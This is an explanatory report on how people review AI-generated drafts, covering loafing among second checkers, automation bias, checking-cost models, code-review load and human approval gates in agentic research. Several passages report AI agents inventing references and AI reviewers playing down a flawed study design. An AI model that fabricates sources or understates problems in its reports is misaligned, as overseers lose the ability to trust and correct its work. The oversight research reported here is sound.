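In Cymek's second experiment, the second inspector could see the first inspector's marks, which were generated by a script. The script marked every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors did (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than solo inspectors (7.6). Seeing the marks did little harm in the last quarter, where second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine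 unmarked targets on average and solo inspectors found 3.21.

Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people did a quality check alongside two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked substantially less and found fewer defects as a result. In another experiment, conducted in a laboratory, two people monitored the same automated chemical plant at the same time. Both cut back so much that together they checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone, as in the 37% case from the arithmetic.

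In the most audit-like of these older studies, two readers checked documents for errors. The second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. The concern for a pair auditing AI drafts is therefore that the auditor may miss more errors when the prompter is careful and the drafts are nearly always clean.

The first inspector can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and bad soldering. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected and marked. The robot followed a script in which it marked every defect on the first 240 boards, then missed five defects on the last 80.

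Of those five defects, people working after the robot found 3.3 on average, and people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups spent about the same amount of time on the boards and looked at nearly all of each one. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those working with the robot searched as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a firm can't judge the quality of an audit by how long the auditor spends on a draft.

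A partnership can still be useful despite this kind of loafing. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if people kept its correct marks, robot and human together found about 94, or 98%. People working alone found about 80%. But people checking after the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed than people working alone would have.

### Crews and groups that decide together

In the experiments above, each person searched separately. When two people watch the same screen or discuss the same recommendation, they may form a single shared judgement.

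*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on aviation tasks. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that an automated aid failed to report, and as likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing unreported problems.

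If a crew does no better than one person, its members may all miss the same errors, make less effort than they would alone, or both. The overall result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, though according to Cymek the researchers suspected reduced effort.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, studied groups that discuss advice from COMPAS, a commercial AI tool that US courts have used to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS is not generative AI, and it produces predictions rather than drafts. Participants recruited online read short profiles of real defendants, saw COMPAS's prediction, and judged whether each person would reoffend within two years. Of the 326 participants, 93 decided alone and the rest formed 92 groups of two or three, which talked in a chat room until they agreed.

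Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, which is not a significant difference. What changed was how often they went along with the system:

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |

Discussion made people more likely to follow the advice whether or not it was good. In the chat logs, for example, some groups used the prediction as a tiebreaker when members disagreed and neither could persuade the other. One participant wrote, "let's just go with the machine."

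Suppose instead that two of the individuals had each decided alone, with independent mistakes, and that an objection from either was enough to overturn the prediction. Only 28% of the wrong predictions would have stood (0.53 × 0.53). But the pair would also have rejected 60% of the correct ones, because both had to accept a prediction for it to stand (1 − 0.63 × 0.63). Nobody in the experiment could look up whether a defendant had reoffended, so they couldn't sort good objections from bad.

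An auditor of the market brief is in a better position because they can settle most disputes about a revenue figure by checking the filing. A second opinion on which company is in the best shape has the same weakness as in the COMPAS study, because two people can disagree with the draft more often than one without being right more often.

### When an AI system extracts and a person verifies

The best evidence on generative AI comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect all the studies on a question and combine their results. This requires data extraction, which means copying the sample sizes, treatments and outcomes from each paper into a table. It is much like copying revenue and margins out of company filings.

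Review teams have long used two people to extract data from papers. Cochrane, an organisation that sets widely followed standards for medical reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. Teams with less time often have one person extract the data and another verify it against the paper. The verifier sees the first person's answer before forming their own, so this is closer to the nurses' primed check.

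Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, replaced the first person with an AI system. In six ongoing reviews, versions of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while other people did the same extraction without AI. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced which answer compared the results. Of 9,341 items from 63 studies, the AI-assisted method got 91.0% right and left major errors in 2.5%, while the human-only method got 89.0% right and left major errors in 2.7%. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

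A person verifying AI output did at least as well as the traditional process, and faster, using models that are now far out of date (the newest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet). That is encouraging for paired review in general. But the comparison is between two complete processes, so it doesn't show what share of Claude's errors the verifier caught. The 91.0% combines what Claude got right with what the verifier corrected.

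Most of the errors that got through under both methods were missing items. This fits the finding that aviation crews failed to notice what an automated aid hadn't reported. A verifier works down a table, comparing each entry with the paper, so nothing prompts them to look for a missing entry. To find it, they have to read the paper and ask what should be in the table.

The two methods disagreed on 22.8% of items, more than their error rates combined (9.0% and 11.0%). Some disagreements must therefore have been between two acceptable answers, such as a longer and a shorter description of the same treatment. Two people who compare their results also need time to resolve differences like these, where neither has made a mistake.

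An AI system can also act as one of two independent extractors. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared data extracted from 30 articles by ChatGPT and the research tool Elicit with data extracted by two people. About nine in ten of the items each tool extracted were correct, and each tool found about nine in ten of the items it should have. How much such a tool would add to a human extractor's work also depends on whether the two miss the same items.

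No published result yet covers the exact arrangement in which one person prompts and another audits, but one study has set out to test it. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol posted in June, describes a comparison between two teams of two. In one team, a person prompts Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract data and a colleague verifies the output. In the other, a person extracts the data by hand and a colleague verifies it. Each team will extract 70 items from each of the same 100 trials of treatments for children.

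The results should show whether an AI draft is a worse starting point for a verifier than a human one. They won't show how much the verifier adds over a prompter who checks alone, because neither team works that way. The protocol will also miss errors that both teams share, because the adjudicator will look for errors only where the teams disagree. If both teams take a number from the wrong row of a confusing table, the study will count it as agreement.

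### Checking the same things or different things

Most of the pairs so far looked for the same errors, but two people can also divide the work. Suppose that 10 of the 20 errors are wrong figures and 10 are weak inferences, and that one person checks only the figures while the other checks only the reasoning. If each catches 60% of the errors in their half, they miss 8, the same as one person checking everything, because only one person looks for each error. To miss only 3.2 errors, as an independent pair does, each would need to catch 84% of the errors in their half. To match the pair whose misses correlate at 0.5, each would need to catch 72%.

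Someone who can concentrate on one kind of error could reach those rates. So if two people checking everything would miss the same errors, dividing the work between them takes less time and may let few additional errors through. But each person may assume the other has checked something that neither has.

If there is time, it is better for both people to check everything and for each to be good at catching different kinds of error. Suppose the prompter, who knows the client, catches 80% of the weak inferences but 20% of the wrong figures, and the auditor, an accountant, does the reverse. Each averages 50%, but the chance that both miss a given error of either kind is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so they leave 3.2 of 20 errors. Two independent checkers who each catch 60% of errors would leave the same number. Two people with identical skills who each catch 50% of both kinds would leave 5.

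ISMP gives a medical example of the opposite. A hospital may require a nurse to recalculate a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the chemotherapy dose, after the prescriber, the computer system, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have already done so. Meanwhile, nobody checks that the order is for the right day of the right treatment cycle. Checking the order against the treatment plan might catch an error that everyone else had missed, while another recalculation would add almost nothing. The equivalent for the market brief would be a third person confirming the nine figures when nobody has checked whether they cover the right period.

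### Keeping the two checks independent

The ward study suggests that checks become primed unless someone works to prevent it. In ISMP's example, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, says that it is five units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check, so the colleague already knows what they're supposed to see. In ISMP's alternative, the second person goes back to the order, recalculates the dose, and only then compares the answer with the syringe. An auditor can do the same by taking the revenue figure from the filing before looking at the one in the draft.

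In a 2016 survey cited by ISMP, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review of why nurses skip or shorten the procedure, lists obstacles such as interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. It also notes that a record of a completed check doesn't establish that the check was independent.

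Checkers can still benefit from talking to each other. In a randomised trial in six French emergency departments, physicians met three times a day to present cases briefly to a colleague and get feedback. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* reports significantly fewer adverse events with these meetings, mainly because there were fewer near misses. A conversation can bring up a question that neither person would have asked alone. It makes sense for both people to check separately and write down what they find before they talk. The overlap between their lists also helps in estimating how many errors they both missed.

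Working separately doesn't help much when the source is misleading. ISMP distinguishes errors that start in one person's head, such as a slip in a calculation, from errors that the surroundings encourage, such as picking up the wrong one of two similar packages. A second person will rarely repeat the first kind but may well repeat the second. The six-month revenue figure in the market brief is an error of the second kind, because two people who open the same page of the filing can both read the wrong column.

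The auditor can avoid this problem by checking the figure a different way. If the June quarter is the company's second, the auditor can add the first quarter's revenue, taken from the previous report, to the figure in the draft. The sum should equal the six-month total. If the draft mistakenly gives the six-month total as the quarter's revenue, the sum will be far too big, and the auditor will find the error without having to notice which column the number came from.

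Individual accountability is the usual remedy for loafing. In the research that Cymek reviews, people loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their contribution. This is a reason to record each auditor's findings under their own name, as well as the pair's joint verdict. But the evidence that individual accountability improves checking is mixed. Cymek told participants in the first experiment that only the team's combined result would count, and they still didn't loaf.

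Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to increase pilots' accountability in a flight simulation with airline-style automated cockpits. This had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible. Recording an auditor's name on a form may not make the auditor read the draft more carefully.

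## Deciding which work needs a second person, and who it should be

Having a second nurse check medicines added about five minutes to each set. That time is easier to justify for preventing a wrong dose than for preventing a typo in a lunch menu, so an organisation has to decide which AI drafts need a second person. That depends partly on how quickly the reviewer finds errors, so the organisation also has to consider who should do the review.

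### When checking pays

Lijo gives a rule for when a draft is worth checking at all, with every cost in minutes. It uses *q*, again the share of drafts that contain an error, and three new quantities:

- *k*, the average time a checker takes to find an error that is there
- *R*, the time it takes to repair an error once the checker has found it
- *c*, the time an escaped error costs later, whoever ends up dealing with it

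The model treats checking as a steady search. After *V* minutes, the chance that the checker has found an error that is there is

1 − exp(−*V*/*k*)

If *k* is 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%.

Finding an error saves *c* − *R* minutes, because the repair takes *R* and avoids a cost of *c*. In the first minute of a check, the chance of finding one is roughly *q*/*k*, so that minute saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes on average. Checking pays if the saving is more than the minute spent, which means

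*q* > *k*/(*c* − *R*)

The longer the check goes on, the likelier it is that any error has already turned up, so each minute saves less than the one before. The checker should stop when another minute would save only a minute, which gives

best checking time = *k* × ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/*k*)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In Lijo's example, *k* is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so an escaped error takes up ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best check takes about 12 minutes.

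Someone who checks for that long still lets an error through in 0.85% of drafts. That share would be the same if the AI system's error rate were 5% or 30%, because they would adjust how long they check. In this model, a more accurate AI system saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through until it is accurate enough that nobody should check at all. Making errors quicker to find does reduce the number that get through.

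The market brief has only nine figures, so its checker can look up all of them. Lijo told the AI reviewers in the experiment that each lookup took 3 minutes and each error they missed would waste 600. A full check took 27 minutes and caught every planted error, so it was worth doing if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. Below that rate, a partial check could still save time. A single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as looking up a random line would have. At an error rate of 2%, that lookup saves an average of 3.8 minutes (0.02 × 0.32 × 600) and takes 3. But in 96% of reviews, the reviewers looked up either everything or nothing.

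In practice *q* is hard to know. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold, an organisation needs an unbroken run of error-free audits. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, or about 67 audits for 4.5% and 352 for 0.85%. Lijo's 140 drafts had no errors, which puts that AI system's error rate below 2.1% at the same confidence level. With these costs, a firm could stop doing full checks of those nine figures, but it would need a new run of audits for a different task or model.

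A firm that has to guess its error rate should guess high. In the ten-hour example, where the true rate is 10%, a checker who estimates a tenth of the true rate loses 33.5 minutes per draft, including time lost to the extra errors that get through, while one who estimates ten times the true rate loses 7 minutes.

The model makes strong assumptions: a draft contains at most one error that matters, every repair works, and the checker decides in advance how long to spend. It also assumes that the checker cares about the total loss, including the part that falls on other people, which someone with a deadline may not. If the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, the formula for the best checking time no longer holds. The rule is still useful for seeing which drafts deserve more attention, but not for setting exact checking times.

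### What the second person adds

Lijo's model has only one checker. The calculations that follow extend it to two people, with invented numbers, and are only an illustration.

Suppose the auditor replaces the prompter as checker and finds errors faster, with *k* at 3 minutes instead of 5. At an error rate of 10%, the best length for a check falls from 12.3 minutes to 8.9. The share of drafts that go out with an error falls from 0.85% to 0.51%, which saves another 2 minutes per draft on average, for a total saving of about 5.4 minutes. Writing a note for the auditor, reading it and discussing the findings could easily take longer than that together. If so, the firm would do better to let the prompter check.

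The auditor adds even less if the prompter has already done the best check. Only 0.85% of drafts then still contain an error, so the auditor should spend about a minute and a half on each, which saves a net half minute per draft.

That result depends on the assumption that the prompter would find any error given enough time. But prompters may be unable to see some errors, such as a weak argument they helped to build. Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error that the prompter would never notice, and that an auditor finds such errors in 5 minutes on average. If an escaped error wastes ten hours, looking for them saves about 2.5 minutes per draft, and a handoff would probably take at least that long. If it wastes a hundred hours, the saving is about 99 minutes. A second check therefore makes most sense where escaped errors would waste many hours and the prompter is likely to miss some of them.

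Each extra reader reduces the time the AI system saves. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task unaided and 109 minutes to review a draft, which GPT-5 generates in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, one full review would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, and two full reviews by different people would limit it to 1.8 times.

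### Choosing the auditor

Subject knowledge probably reduces *k* the most. An accountant knows to check for a six-month figure where a quarterly one belongs. Someone without that knowledge may take longer to find the error or never find it.

An auditor who knows too little can also make a good draft worse. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks either alone or with one of 13 AI models. Experts graded the results out of 7. On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, people working alone averaged 3.52 and people with an AI model averaged 4.34.

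Merali also had each model do these tasks by itself. The models' grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. People averaged about 4.3 whether they used the weakest models or the best, so they improved on the weakest models' work but fell short of what the best models produced alone.

Merali concludes that people can improve a model's output only if it is not much better than their own, and that they make the best output worse, bringing it closer to their own level. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because participants were using the model rather than auditing a finished draft. Some may have mostly written their own answers, since they rated their use of the model at only 3.59 out of 5 on average. Still, a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's $15 fee. Many of those with the strongest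 models could presumably have earned this bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged, but apparently didn't realise it.

The risk in paired review is that the auditor rewrites an argument they don't fully understand. If no expert is available, it seems safer to give the auditor questions they can settle from a source, such as whether the nine figures match the filings, and have them report doubts about the reasoning without changing it.

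Seniority is a rough guide to subject knowledge. In the 2026 trial of nurses, only the experienced ones did better in pairs. A senior person may also find it easier to tell a colleague that the work isn't good enough. But senior people's time is expensive, and a polished draft can impress a manager as easily as anyone else. A junior accountant who has an hour to check a column of revenue figures is probably a better choice than a director who has five minutes.

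That hour has to be part of the auditor's job. If auditing is added to a full workload, every careful check delays the auditor's own work, and they will weigh that delay instead of the costs in Lijo's model.

The auditor also needs the authority to refuse the work, even if someone else gives the formal approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes between a review that only records a rejection and one that can stop the work from going ahead. If an auditor can only record a rejection, a brief can still go to the client after the auditor has found a wrong revenue figure in it.

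### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, had emailed staff about new safeguards. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), which cites that report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

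In a public statement, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports the sign-off rule as fact and doesn't mention the denial, so anyone citing the rule as an example of paired review should check whether their source includes it.

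Other internal documents describe a different rule. According to NDTV, citing Business Insider, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of its most important systems. Engineers had to get two people to review any change to these systems before making it, and to use an internal tool for documentation and approval. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell calls this sort of measure "controlled friction".

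Amazon's denial and the reported reset may both be accurate. Amazon denied only a rule for engineers working with AI tools. The reset, as NDTV describes it, depended on which system an engineer was changing and apparently applied whether or not they had used AI.

The two rules also select different work. Sending junior engineers' AI-assisted changes to senior engineers targets changes that are more likely to be wrong (high *q*) and gives them to people who should find errors quickly (low *k*). The reset targets changes that would do the most damage (high *c*). A firm usually knows which systems its customers depend on, but it may struggle to tell which changes are AI-assisted, particularly now that AI writes so much code. The engineer who followed the outdated wiki might not have thought of the change as AI-assisted.

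Neither rule works if people can go around it. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the March 5 outage, according to the documents NDTV describes, which followed a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. An additional reviewer wouldn't have seen that change either. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after an earlier incident in December, which it blamed on misconfigured access controls and not on AI. That requirement comes closer to solving the problem because the second person controls whether the first can make the change.

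### More drafts than reviewers can read

Any rule that adds reviewers requires staff that a company may not have. Roytburg notes that Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January, though many were managers and it isn't clear how many of those laid off reviewed code. Even companies that aren't cutting staff may run short of reviewers, because the number of AI-generated drafts can grow much faster than a company can hire people to read them.

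Software development has the best records of people reviewing each other's work. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which somebody else usually reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that set its developers a "2x" target. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three reviews a month throughout, so reviewers evidently didn't take on the extra work.

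AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance than comparable ones by the same developer. They drew more comments but needed no more rounds of revision, so the extra time seems to have been spent on reading and discussion.

The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise. This is some evidence that the lost human reviews weren't catching much, or that the AI reviews made up for them. But a company undoes a change only when somebody notices a problem, and some errors take a long time to show.

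*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a smaller effect in a larger sample of between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The review rate among "fleet operators", the heaviest users of AI agents, fell below 30%, though it was only about 50% before such agents existed.

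Reviewers also commented much less. By June 2026, the rate of comments on AI-assisted pull requests had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level. The rate on other pull requests had fallen to 46%, so AI authorship explains only part of the decline. Reviewers may have less attention for everyone's work because they have so many AI drafts to read, or developers may now discuss code elsewhere.

AI reviewers don't necessarily shorten the review queue. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that bot-written pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot were 21.5% less likely to be accepted at any given time than pull requests without a Copilot review. The difference may be due more to the bots' code than to Copilot's reviews. Either way, a person still had to decide what to do with the pull requests.

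### Rationing the auditor's time

When auditors are busy, their time is worth more than anyone else's because time spent on one draft is unavailable for another. If it is worth three times as much, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile in the ten-hour example rises from 0.85% to 2.5%, and the best checking time for a draft from a system with a 10% error rate falls from 12 minutes to about 7. An organisation short of auditors should therefore skip more drafts and spend less time on each of the rest.

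The simplest way to choose which work needs a second person is to sort it into risk tiers by how much harm a missed error would do. The table gives the best checking time in minutes, using Lijo's formula with *k* = 5 and *R* = 10.

| Cost of an escaped error | 1% of drafts have an error | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 10 hours | 0.8 | 12.3 | 17.8 |
| 100 hours | 12.4 | 23.9 | 29.4 |

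An internal summary rarely needs a check if somebody can correct it with an email, and it belongs in the top row. A brief that a client will use to make an investment belongs in the bottom row and is worth checking even if the AI system is nearly always right.

Programmers already seem to do something like this. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in the projects it examined, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests went through without review, compared with 41% of changes that tidied existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For human programmers' changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% whatever the type. Customers never run the tests, but a faulty test can let faulty code through later, so an error missed in a test may do more harm than it appears to.

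Confidence scores from an AI system can be an unreliable way to choose which drafts a person reviews, because the number flagged can depend heavily on how the system is set up. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups of the same model. All eight were 68% to 70% accurate, but a rule that sent every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have sent 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another. This was partly because the score sometimes came from a point in the output before the final answer.

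Agreement between set-ups was no safer to rely on. For 191 of the questions, all eight set-ups gave the same answer, which differed from the human coders' answer. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may have more useful confidence scores, but a firm would need to compare those scores with audited drafts before relying on them.

**Sampling.** A firm can also audit a random share of its drafts. This catches few errors. If 10% of drafts contain an error and an auditor with a 90% catch rate checks one draft in five, 8.2% of drafts still go out with an error. The purpose of sampling is to estimate *q* and notice when it changes. Random samples from the low-risk tier are especially useful, because otherwise nobody would discover if the tier were riskier than it looks.

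An auditor can check nine figures completely, but may never feel finished with a forty-page report. The prompter can help by asking the AI system for a shorter draft, or by sending the auditor only the pages that the client's decision depends on. Splitting a report into ten handoffs is less helpful, because the auditor then has to work out the context ten times.

**Submission limits.** These measures won't help for long if drafts arrive faster than auditors can handle them. If a team can audit 10 drafts a day and receives 12, then after 20 working days 40 drafts are waiting, which is four days' work. Limiting how many unaudited drafts each prompter can have in the queue prevents this and gives prompters a reason to check their drafts before submitting them.

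Code reviewers have some reason to want limits. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written pull requests, most respondents reported a higher volume of these requests. 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem, and 34.8% called them a minor one.

A firm could set a lower limit for people whose drafts often fail. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the main predictors of acceptance for both human and AI-written code. But reviewers may accept a colleague's work because they know the colleague. A limit based on acceptance would then favour insiders, so one based on errors found in random audits would be fairer.

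### Where in a long process to check

Many AI systems now work through a long series of steps before they return anything. An auditor who sees only the final draft may find that the second step was wrong and that everything after it is useless. If someone asks about the December sales before the AI system writes the market brief, the auditor can avoid checking nine figures for the wrong quarter.

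Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested early checks in social science research. AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out whole studies, from choosing a research question to writing the paper, using four large datasets. In half of the 200 runs of the main experiment, they worked without interruption. In the other half, a person had to approve the work at three points, which Zhu and colleagues call gates:

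1. the research question, before any analysis
2. the method for separating cause from coincidence, before seeing the final estimates
3. the finished paper, before publication

Critical failures fell from 72% of runs to 16%. Failed runs whose main problem was a question the data couldn't answer fell from 17 to 4, and those whose main problem was an invented reference or other fabrication fell from 21 to 3.

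The improvement can't all be credited to the gates, because the runs with gates also used fixed computer code to prepare the data and calculate the results. In the other runs, the AI agents wrote their own code for this. Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies to separate the effects of the two changes, with 20 for each combination. The table gives the percentage that failed.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
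|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20 | 35 |
| AI-written code | 45 | 70 |

Adding the gates reduced failures by 15 percentage points with fixed code and 25 points without it. These reductions are worthwhile if real, but they are much smaller than the drop from 72% to 16%, and with 20 runs per cell, either could be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues also count a run as a success if the person at a gate refuses to approve a flawed study. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad research out of journals, but a 16% failure rate then doesn't mean that 84% of the papers were good. Only 65% of the runs with gates had a credible method for establishing cause and effect.

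In one run, the AI system proposed to measure the effect of a rural health insurance scheme in China by comparing rural residents with city dwellers. The comparison makes sense only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test showed that they weren't. The AI reviewers noticed the problem but played it down in early drafts. The person in charge refused to approve the study at the final gate, after the AI system had written it up. An earlier refusal would have saved that work, though the time people spend reading an AI system's write-up is a greater loss than the effort of writing it.

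The experiment didn't record how long the gatekeepers spent or what they looked at. It also didn't test the three gates separately, so it can't show which gate to keep if there is time for only one. Jarmak recommends an early check in a similar situation, when a coding agent has strayed from the task and a programmer restarts it from a cleaned-up list of requirements. The recommendation is that a person should review the high-consequence requirements before the agent treats them as settled.

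A person can also wait to review the work until the AI system has finished correcting itself. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a process in which one AI model answers questions about financial reports and a stronger one scores each answer and suggests improvements. This repeats for up to ten rounds. Accuracy rose from 53.6% in the first round to 78.3% in the second and 88.7% in the tenth. Someone who checked the first answers would have spent much of their time on errors the models later fixed.

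The remaining question is which finished answers can skip human review. Cho and Sun wanted at most 5% of the answers that skipped it to be wrong. Under rules that released an answer once the second model had scored it at least 0.90 or 0.95 for several rounds in a row, 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. Rules that required repeated perfect scores met the 5% limit but released at most 1.3% of answers.

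They got further by having experts evaluate a large number of answers first, then choosing a release rule that the evaluations supported. In most cases, the correct answers from an existing benchmark stood in for the experts' judgments. With 1,000 evaluations, an average of 2.5% of later answers could skip review, and with 5,000, about 24% could. Only 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. When 24% of answers skip review, it takes about 20,700 questions to save as many reviews as the 5,000 evaluations required, so the method suits a bank that asks the same kind of question all day better than a firm that writes a few briefs a week.

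On a harder set of questions, 800 evaluations were not enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit. The second model's scores were also hard to interpret. Of the answers that reached a score of 0.90 in the first round, 13.5% were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that reached it later. But of the 238 answers that first reached a perfect score after the first round, only two were wrong. Cho and Sun needed the correct answers to find out that a late pass was a bad sign at 0.90 but a good sign at a perfect score.

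## Handing the draft to the auditor

A prompter who sends a draft to an auditor has to decide what to send with it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California lawsuit against an insurance company, a lawyer sent AI-generated research to colleagues at another firm without telling them where it came from, and false citations ended up in a brief to the court.

### Lacey v. State Farm

The plaintiff's lawyers came from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to resolve a dispute over which documents the insurer could withhold, and in April 2025 Wilner asked for a further brief on the question. The sanctions order (C.D. Cal., 2025) and the sworn statements attached to it describe what happened next:

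1. On April 9, an Ellis George partner emailed an outline of the brief to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates. The sender had used three AI tools for the research and didn't mention it.
2. The associate wrote the brief, adding cases from a legal database. The associate verified those cases but assumed that someone had already checked the ones in the outline.
3. The K&L Gates partner gave high-level comments and presumed that somebody would check the citations before filing.
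4. Ellis George took over the final version. Its partner assumed that the citation check was complete, and the firm submitted the brief on April 14.
5. Wilner couldn't verify two of the citations and emailed the lawyers that afternoon. About two hours later they sent a version without those two errors but with about half a dozen others. They still didn't mention AI.
6. Wilner ordered them to explain under oath, and only then learned about the AI tools.

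About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Wilner threw out the briefs and refused to order the insurer to produce any more of the disputed material. The two firms had to pay $31,100, made up of $26,100 for Wilner's fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's legal costs. Wilner didn't penalise any lawyer individually.

Several lawyers handled the brief, and each thought someone else had checked the citations or would. Looking up a case takes a minute or two, and the associate had done it for the others. A sentence in the April 9 email saying that the citations came from AI tools and nobody had checked them might have prevented the problem. But it might not have been enough, because when Wilner told the lawyers that two citations looked wrong, they fixed those two and sent the rest back.

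### What to send with the draft

An auditor needs to know five things:

- **The intent.** This includes who will use the work, what they will use it for, and any requirements that the prompter settled along the way. The prompt alone may not cover all of this.
- **The sources.** The auditor needs whatever the prompter gave the AI system, including emails and notes. It's better to send the whole filing than a link to the exact line, because an auditor who goes straight to the prompter's line may read the same wrong column.
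- **What the AI system produced.** A draft may combine AI text with the prompter's own, as the Lacey brief combined the outline's citations with the associate's.
- **What the prompter has checked, and how.** "I compared the revenue figures with the filings" is more useful than "I checked it".
- **What remains doubtful.** The prompter may have failed to find support for a claim, or may suspect that the request itself was wrong.

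LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building programs (the name has nothing to do with large language models), expects the description of a proposed change to cover its purpose, approach, expected impact and any open questions. It strongly recommends that contributors write this description themselves, so that they have to understand the work.

There is little direct evidence that better notes lead to better reviews. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) links how AI agents describe their code changes to how people respond, and suggests that a clearly organised description may help reviewers understand a change's purpose sooner. But agents may write clearer descriptions of simpler changes, which could explain some of the link.

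The note should also name someone who can answer questions. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about how they review code written by people and by AI systems. Of these, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for code written by a person.

### Whether to include the conversation

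The prompter could also send the full conversation with the AI system, which would show the auditor why the draft uses one measure of profit instead of another. But the conversation might take longer to read than the draft, and it may contain the kind of persuasive replies that GPT-4 gave the BCG consultants. Programmers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), which proposes a tool for AI-assisted programming, disagreed about whether seeing the history would affect how they review code.

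The most detailed test so far used AI reviewers, so it offers only tentative evidence about human ones. A coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own, logs its messages, the commands it runs and their results. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had three agents each attempt 113 programming tasks. An AI model compared the results with reference solutions and listed 882 problems that a good review might raise. AI reviewers who had seen neither the list nor the reference solutions then looked for problems, with different amounts of help from the log.

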